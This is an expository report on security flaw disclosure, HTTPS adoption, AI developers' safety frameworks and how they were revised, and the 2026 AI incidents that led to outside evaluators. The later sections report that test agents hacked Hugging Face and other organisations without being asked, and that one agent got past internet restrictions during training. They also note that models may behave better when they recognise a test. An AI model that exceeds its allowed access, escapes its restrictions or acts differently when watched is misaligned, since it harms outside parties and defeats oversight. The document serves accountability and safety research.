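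An agency's promise did not bind prosecutors, but in May 2022 the Justice Department told them not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, enacted in 1986. The research has to avoid harming people and serve mainly to improve security, so someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet gets no protection. The policy doesn't prevent states from prosecuting or companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

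Larger hacking conferences now require speakers to report a flaw to the company concerned before presenting it. Organisers control access to an audience that researchers want, as journal editors control publication, so the norm binds the researchers who find flaws as well as the vendors.

An organisation may invite reports of security flaws without its staff knowing how to handle them. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's advertised reporting programme to tell it about a flaw in its recycling app. The council announced a data breach and reported him to the police, who concluded that he had broken no law. The council later called his report "well intentioned".

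### Device makers before and after a law

The spread of the practice is best documented among makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, televisions and door locks. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), written for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, counts how many of these makers had a public way for researchers to report a flaw. Britain asked for this in a voluntary code in October 2018. On 29 April 2024 it became a legal requirement for products sold there, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

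| Year | Makers with a reporting policy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | – |
| 2019 | 13.3% | +3.6 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | +5.6 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | +2.7 |
| 2022 | 27.1% | +5.5 |
| 2023 (much larger sample) | 24.0% | −3.1 |
| 2024 (British law in force) | 35.6% | +11.6 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | +4.9 |

The law seems to have caused the jump in 2024, but it is hard to say how much of the later level it explains. In 2022 the researchers projected from the existing trend that just under 40% of makers would have a policy by 2025, which is almost exactly what happened. After enlarging the sample in 2023, they lowered that projection to below 35%. The law added about six points by 2025 if the second projection is right, but hardly any if the first is.

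The British law also requires makers to tell people who report security flaws when they can expect a response, which few did voluntarily. The share of makers with both a reporting policy and some information about response times more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. The law appears to have had more effect by this more specific measure, and some of the new policies mention it by name.

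Britain's seat-belt law worked much faster, but it applied to everyone the observers counted. Panesar and colleagues count makers worldwide, some of which may sell nothing in Britain. The market also keeps changing. Only 16 of the 68 makers that joined the sample in 2025 had a policy, so newcomers lower the average even as established companies improve.

Makers of popular products are more likely to have a policy for reporting security flaws. In 2025 the researchers sampled up to 15 leading makers from each of several retailers and found that 86% of those at British shops had a policy, compared with about 77% at American shops. All the leading makers at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one, but only nine of the 15 on Amazon's British site did. The American figure had risen from 45% in one year, although the US had no comparable law. Manufacturers may have written one policy for all their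 markets, but the researchers had also changed how they drew the sample, which could account for some of the rise.

Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* found that only 28% of 75 well-known makers lacked an easily found security contact. A year later, Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) put the figure at 13%. Most companies that still ignore researchers are obscure, and a few are hard to identify. Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's site with no brand name, so anyone who found a flaw in it would not have known whom to tell.

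Some reporting policies do not work in practice. In 2025, the link for reporting flaws printed in Tefal's manuals no longer worked, and the security contact file of Life360, which makes tracking tags, had been expired for almost three years. Six makers with policies still asked people who found flaws never to publish anything. Policies are easy to count, but the only way to find out whether anyone reads the reports is to send one.

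Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required makers of products with digital elements to notify authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, gives the time limits as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller report. From December 2027, makers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy. Project Zero generally refuses to share unfixed flaws with third parties because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slower fixes. The European reporting rule carries less of that risk than a duty to report all unfixed flaws would, because it covers only flaws that some attackers already know. The rule is too new to show whether makers comply.

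### Encryption by default

Since the mid-1990s, browsers and websites have been able to encrypt the traffic between them with HTTPS, the secure form of the web's protocol, which prevents others on the network from reading or altering it. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a digital document that lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. For most of that time, site owners typically had to buy certificates and renew them by hand, and many saw no reason to do so unless they took payments.

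In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing certificates free and automatically to anyone who controlled a website. Its yearly updates used Firefox data to report the share of page loads that were encrypted:

| Date | Encrypted page loads in Firefox |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | under 40% |
| End of 2016 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

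Google's figures for Chrome are higher at the end of the period. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The two browsers have different users, but most of the change happened within five years in both.

Browser makers also made the lack of encryption visible. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The largest yearly gain in the Firefox series came in 2017, so the wider warning cannot have caused most of the growth, although some site owners may have acted early because they knew it was coming. Free certificates, the first warnings and large hosting companies all influenced sites at about the same time, and the totals don't show how much each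 contributed.

The hosting companies could turn on encryption for site owners who had never thought about it. In April 2016 WordPress.com did this for all the sites it hosted, using certificates from Let's Encrypt. Millions of pages could become safer even if only a few people changed their minds. Visitors didn't have to change their behaviour, unlike people who had to start wearing seat belts or helmets. Adopting encryption also didn't expose anyone to ridicule or give a rival an advantage.

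The encrypted share then levelled off. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where trusted certificates are hard to get. Excluding this traffic raises the encrypted share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to public sites, it found that many could switch to encryption fairly easily but had not paid attention to it.

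Chrome's developers dealt with the remainder by changing the default. Chrome had begun trying the encrypted version of a site first in 2021 and added an optional warning in 2022, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that it had turned this warning on for everyone, according to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026). Chrome now asks for permission before it opens an unencrypted site, unless the address is private, and asks again only if the user has not visited the site for at least two weeks.

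The warning annoyed few people because Chrome introduced it after most sites had adopted encryption. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. American regulators, by contrast, imposed the seat-belt ignition interlock when few people wore belts. Chrome's users can also click past the warning or turn it off.

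A browser's defaults are powerful because browser makers control how people reach websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on an older kind of key, after which Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Few site owners can ignore that. But the same power would let a browser maker impose a bad rule just as quickly, and website owners have no vote on it.

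### Flaw reports for AI models

AI developers have inherited the reporting system built for ordinary software, but it fits their products imperfectly. A researcher can examine a phone she has bought without asking its maker, but to test a model that runs on a developer's servers, she needs an account, which the developer can close. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research and so expose researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such research.

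In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a fuller system, with a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, including security failures and harmful or discriminatory output, and would protect people who followed the rules. A coordinating centre would send each report to every company affected by the flaw. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend sharing reports this way, because different developers' models often have the same weakness, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may never hear of a flaw in that model.

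Developers have adopted parts of this. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 64% had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, even if only an email address. That is well above the 40% of device makers with a policy, but just 18% of the AI companies mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies that did address such risks mostly accepted reports of familiar kinds of security failure:

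| Type of AI flaw | Policies accepting reports, where they addressed it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as exposing data | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Getting a model to ignore its safety rules ("jailbreaking") | 27% |
| False statements presented as fact ("hallucination") | 17% |

Most of the public incidents in Piao and colleagues' data concerned harmful content, which many companies refuse to treat as a reportable flaw. They have some reason to refuse, since a model can produce an objectionable answer in countless ways, and paying for each example would cost a great deal without showing how to prevent the next. But a researcher with evidence of a serious pattern may have nowhere to send it. When Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it too excluded jailbreaks and told people to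 report bad content through its products.

Some developers do pay for evidence that their safety rules fail. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for general ways around certain safeguards against biological misuse. They selected the participants, and OpenAI required them to keep their findings confidential. This leaves the developer to decide what the public learns, much as software vendors did before the people who found flaws began setting deadlines for disclosure.

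A 90-day deadline may not solve that problem. It is based on the assumption that a vendor can fix the flaw if it tries, but Piao and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model the way they patch ordinary software. If retraining suppresses a fault in some conversations but not others, the finder and the developer could disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed. They would need to agree on a test for a fix before a deadline could put pressure on anyone.

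## AI developers' published safety policies and model reports

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model usually knows little about how it was tested beyond what the developer has published. Developers publish two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if they appear. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish versions of both, seven years after researchers first proposed reports of this kind. Publication is now common, but companies have weakened many of the promises in their frameworks.

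### From model cards to safety frameworks

In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, stating what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. System cards extended the idea to the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

In July 2023, seven companies including Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and a few more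 joined later. xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

Twelve developers have now published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list six others that made the Seoul pledge but had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. The Paris deadline seems to have led some companies to publish sooner, much as the medical journals' deadline led researchers to register trials sooner. But journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, and no one had similar power over a company that missed the Paris deadline.

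A related practice faded quickly. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed possible harms and let them answer no, and the separate statement stopped being a standard part of a paper. Like the medical journals, NeurIPS could set conditions for publication, but it required the statement for only one year. The rule was also harder to enforce than a demand for a registration number, because a reviewer can hardly tell whether a speculative paragraph about society is any good.

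### Whether companies disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and who tested it before release, and 36 cover its use, such as how the company enforces its rules against misuse. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

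| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | +4 |

The five companies in the table averaged 38 in both 2023 and 2025, so by this measure their disclosure did not increase overall. Their scores did become more alike, as the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 42 points to 15 over the same period. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. Such a company needs only to keep up with what its peers disclose.

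The yearly averages are hard to compare. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and many of the others became stricter. For example, a vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but now the company must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies and the way information was gathered also changed. Researchers collected the information themselves in 2023 and asked companies to write reports in 2024. In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high, partly because they could reveal things outsiders couldn't find. These changes in method therefore explain some of the rise in 2024 and some of the fall in 2025. The paper also gives Meta and Anthropic two different scores each, three points apart, so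 small changes mean little.

Comparing individual disclosures gives firmer evidence of a decline. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven of the 23 that the researchers approached in 2025.

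Commercial incentives may explain much of the difference between companies. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM sells to other businesses, which may want to know what data a model was trained on before they take on the legal risk of using it. Google said that revealing how much computing power it used could help rivals work out its methods.

Companies were more open about testing than about training. On average they earned 27% of the points for openness about what goes into a model and 46% for openness about the model itself. They usually published the results of risk tests, but seldom with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency".

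### What the frameworks promise

The index covers much besides safety, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked only at the twelve safety frameworks and compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it did not mention a practice to 100% if it committed the company to an exemplary version. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

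| Part of risk management | Median framework | Best provisions from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied its peers' best provision on every point would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy board committees, risk officers and internal audits from older industries, but most have not. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet.

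The frameworks also left companies a lot of discretion. No company committed to a proper process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none defined how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a long document may outscore a careful one with a short document. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and xAI left them out of the version it published that August. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped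 to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The standard they chose is also demanding, because the other industries had decades to develop their practices.

### How promises change between versions

Stelling and colleagues complained that outsiders often cannot tell whether a revised framework reflects new knowledge or a weaker commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of each revision companies explain, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers. It defines a commitment as any statement that the company will, aims to or may do something. It counts a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, when it applies, how firmly it binds, who must act, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.

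For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or general area, but not the direction or substance of the change | 134 | 34% |
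| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to clearly announce 64% of material changes on the strict count, which combines the last two rows, and 30% on the lenient count, which includes only the last row. A change by Google DeepMind illustrates the difference. Its framework had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its pace. The next version dropped the reference to doubling, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a looser clause on outside testing, and did not mention this among the twelve items in its list of changes. Meta, however, openly stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

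Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to non-binding recommendations. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, just under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks, counting the mixed cases.

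Companies announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings lacked a clear announcement. On the lenient count, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to have described weakenings more vaguely rather than omitted them more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what is new.

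AI models did most of the coding. A version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, classified every commitment first, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Other Claude models checked a sample, but no other person coded the texts independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but their agreement on how clearly the company had announced the change was much lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate depends heavily on judgement, as it fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate barely moved, but it falls to 49% when counting changed sections instead of individual commitments. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies leave a large share of changes unclear, but the exact share is less certain.

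Old versions of a safety framework can be harder to find than a clinical trial's original registry entry. Zhu had to get some from the Internet Archive, and nine files had changed without a new version number. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for the largest one, from February 2026.

### Competition and the pause pledge

Testing a model and writing up the results takes time, which a company may not want to spend when a rival is about to release something similar. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer reports. The White House pledge covered only "significant" releases and set no deadline, so either company could argue that it had kept the pledge. Until Google published that information, nobody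 outside the company could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

A developer loses far more by pausing development than by publishing a report late. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of larger models or delaying their release whenever its safety measures could not keep up. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced that general commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Under the new version, Anthropic would still pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

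Version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development for safety's sake only if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company said it wanted commitments that would be difficult but achievable for one company in current conditions, and that it would keep describing the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. It also said it preferred to acknowledge the difficulties openly and restructure the policy before its models reached higher levels of risk.

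There is a reasonable case for this change. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence to less careful developers, and its pledge to pause doesn't protect anyone if everyone expects the company to break it. Like Schelling's hockey players, a company might refuse to act alone but accept a rule that also bound its rivals. But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is probably when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

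Other developers' policies contain similar exceptions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, because each company that weakens its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same.

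Anthropic explained the end of the pause pledge at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can revise their policies more openly. By Zhu's strict count, however, the company did not clearly announce 58 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The revision also added 26 commitments. Anthropic now promises to pause in fewer situations but to publish more, and it releases reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

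### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing one late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now break the law. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

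This penalty gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. In June 2026, for example, xAI dropped a rule that its models must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. It replaced the rule with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation for the change, so whether the law influenced it is unknown.

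The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which companies can meet by signing a code of practice. Signatories must maintain a safety framework, review it at least every twelve months, record how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They do not have to publish the framework, so a signatory such as Mistral could satisfy the regulator without the public ever seeing it. The duties began in August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. By late 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code and xAI part of it, according to Wan and colleagues, while Meta had refused.

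Early evidence suggests that the Californian law has not led companies to announce revisions more clearly. By Zhu's strict count, companies did not clearly announce 60% of material changes in three revisions before January 2026, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision. Zhu does not call this a violation, and the law does not define a material modification.

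A legal minimum can also replace a stricter voluntary practice. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and said only that it was adjusting the schedule to match its regulatory obligations.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anyone could then check the list against the text. Companies could still comply without making the important changes clear, for instance by listing them among hundreds of trivial edits.

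Both sets of rules are less detailed about models that companies use only internally. The Californian law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, and the European code asks them to report how they use a model to build and test others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information to give. They want companies to disclose, for example, how long these models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. Because such details could help competitors or push them to automate their own research faster, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders.

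### Annual reviews and four-month doublings

Safety frameworks went from one company's experiment to a legal requirement in California in 27 months, counting from Anthropic's first policy. That is faster than most of the older cases, including the 21 years Britain took to go from evidence on seat belts to a law. But the kind of danger that seat belts addressed changed little between 1962 and 1983, whereas AI models change while companies and legislators work out the rules.

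One measure of that change is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Anthropic published its policy, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before California's law took effect. A later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, so the horizon grew roughly 70- to 90-fold.

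METR estimated that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated a longer doubling time of 4.2 months when the measure requires success 80% of the time. At that slower rate, the horizon grows by less than a fifth in the 30 days that California allows for publishing a revised framework, and about sevenfold in the twelve months that the European code allows between reviews. It would have grown less than threefold under Microsoft's old six-month schedule.

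These figures suggest that a framework can become outdated between reviews even if its developer meets every deadline. They do not show that AI becomes seven times as dangerous in a year, since most of the tasks involve software and a longer task is not necessarily more harmful. A fixed review schedule suited seat belts better than it suits a product that may gain a dangerous ability a month after its last review. Some frameworks have tried to tie tests to capability instead. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements. Version 3.0 dropped the computing trigger and kept only a schedule.

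## AI incident reports and outside evaluators

Outsiders need more than a developer's safety framework. Incident reports can show when its models have behaved dangerously, and evaluators with enough access to the company can check whether it followed the framework. Developers began to offer much more incident reporting and outside evaluation in 2026, within months of an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

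### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that a swarm of more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

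Hugging Face publicly disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI learned only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who spoke first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended |
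| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Tests from April onwards | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 days from the earliest tests |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | 5 days at most |

(Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's in September.)

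Each lag includes both the time a company took to notice what its models had done and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so the attack may have prompted Anthropic to review its earlier tests. The September incident became public much sooner after it happened, but OpenAI was presumably watching more closely by then, and one case is too few to show that quick reporting has become a habit.

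ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of further admissions after the July attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, according to Reuters, and OpenAI released accounts of six more incidents, along with a voluntary procedure for reporting such events. Companies probably found it easier to admit to incidents after OpenAI had taken most of the embarrassment. Similarly, the first players to change colour in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment faced the largest penalty.

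Nobody outside the companies knows what share of incidents they disclose. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has yet to prove that figure, which depends on what counts as an incident. If it is roughly right, the well-known cases are a small part of the total.

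The lawsuit also shows a weakness of voluntary reporting. NASA removes pilots' names from their reports, but an AI company publishes incident reports under its own name, and a court may later treat them as evidence against the company.

### Evaluators before the pledges

Outsiders were testing AI models well before July, but often only the finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, so a dangerous one could do harm before any outsider has seen it. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors models everywhere they run. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests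 models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company. But the July attack supports the argument, since it came from agents still inside a developer's own testing.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it, including the models' raw written reasoning. The attack therefore sped up a practice that these four developers had begun to accept months before.

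After the attack, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI. A planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, according to Reuters, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

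METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to its comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had drafted and redacted the report partly with the worry that it could deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. An evaluator that depends on such invitations has a reason to soften its reports even if the company doesn't ask it to.

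### From pledge to accord in seventeen days

On 12 September Amodei announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained models as well as the finished products. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would offer it too.

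Anthropic and OpenAI would choose their own evaluators and could decline to invite them back. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

Evaluators quickly tried to settle the terms. On 18 September a group of them, the AI Evaluator Forum, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers had signed by October. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have:

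- no ownership ties to the company, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings;
- colleagues from several organisations, with different expertise and the freedom to say where they disagree;
- the right to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding; and
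- the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. It wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, and to check whether its teams had followed the conditions in them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wanted the right to request redactions and time to fix problems before assessors published them, as software vendors have under Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

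On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters it leaves open how evaluators should work. A promise by one company had spread to six in 17 days, partly because the accord left out employee-like access, the hardest part to deliver.

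### Who decides what evaluators publish

Later in September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that Anthropic had started to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks.

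Shortly before that announcement, Reuters reported a dispute over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

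Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

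Anthropic's answer therefore confirms part of the report, because a company that approves a new evaluator's text has editorial control over it. OpenAI's distinction between redaction and approval is reasonable in principle but may be hard to maintain. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider their most valuable information often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

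### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before OpenAI announced its evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to the newsletter thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

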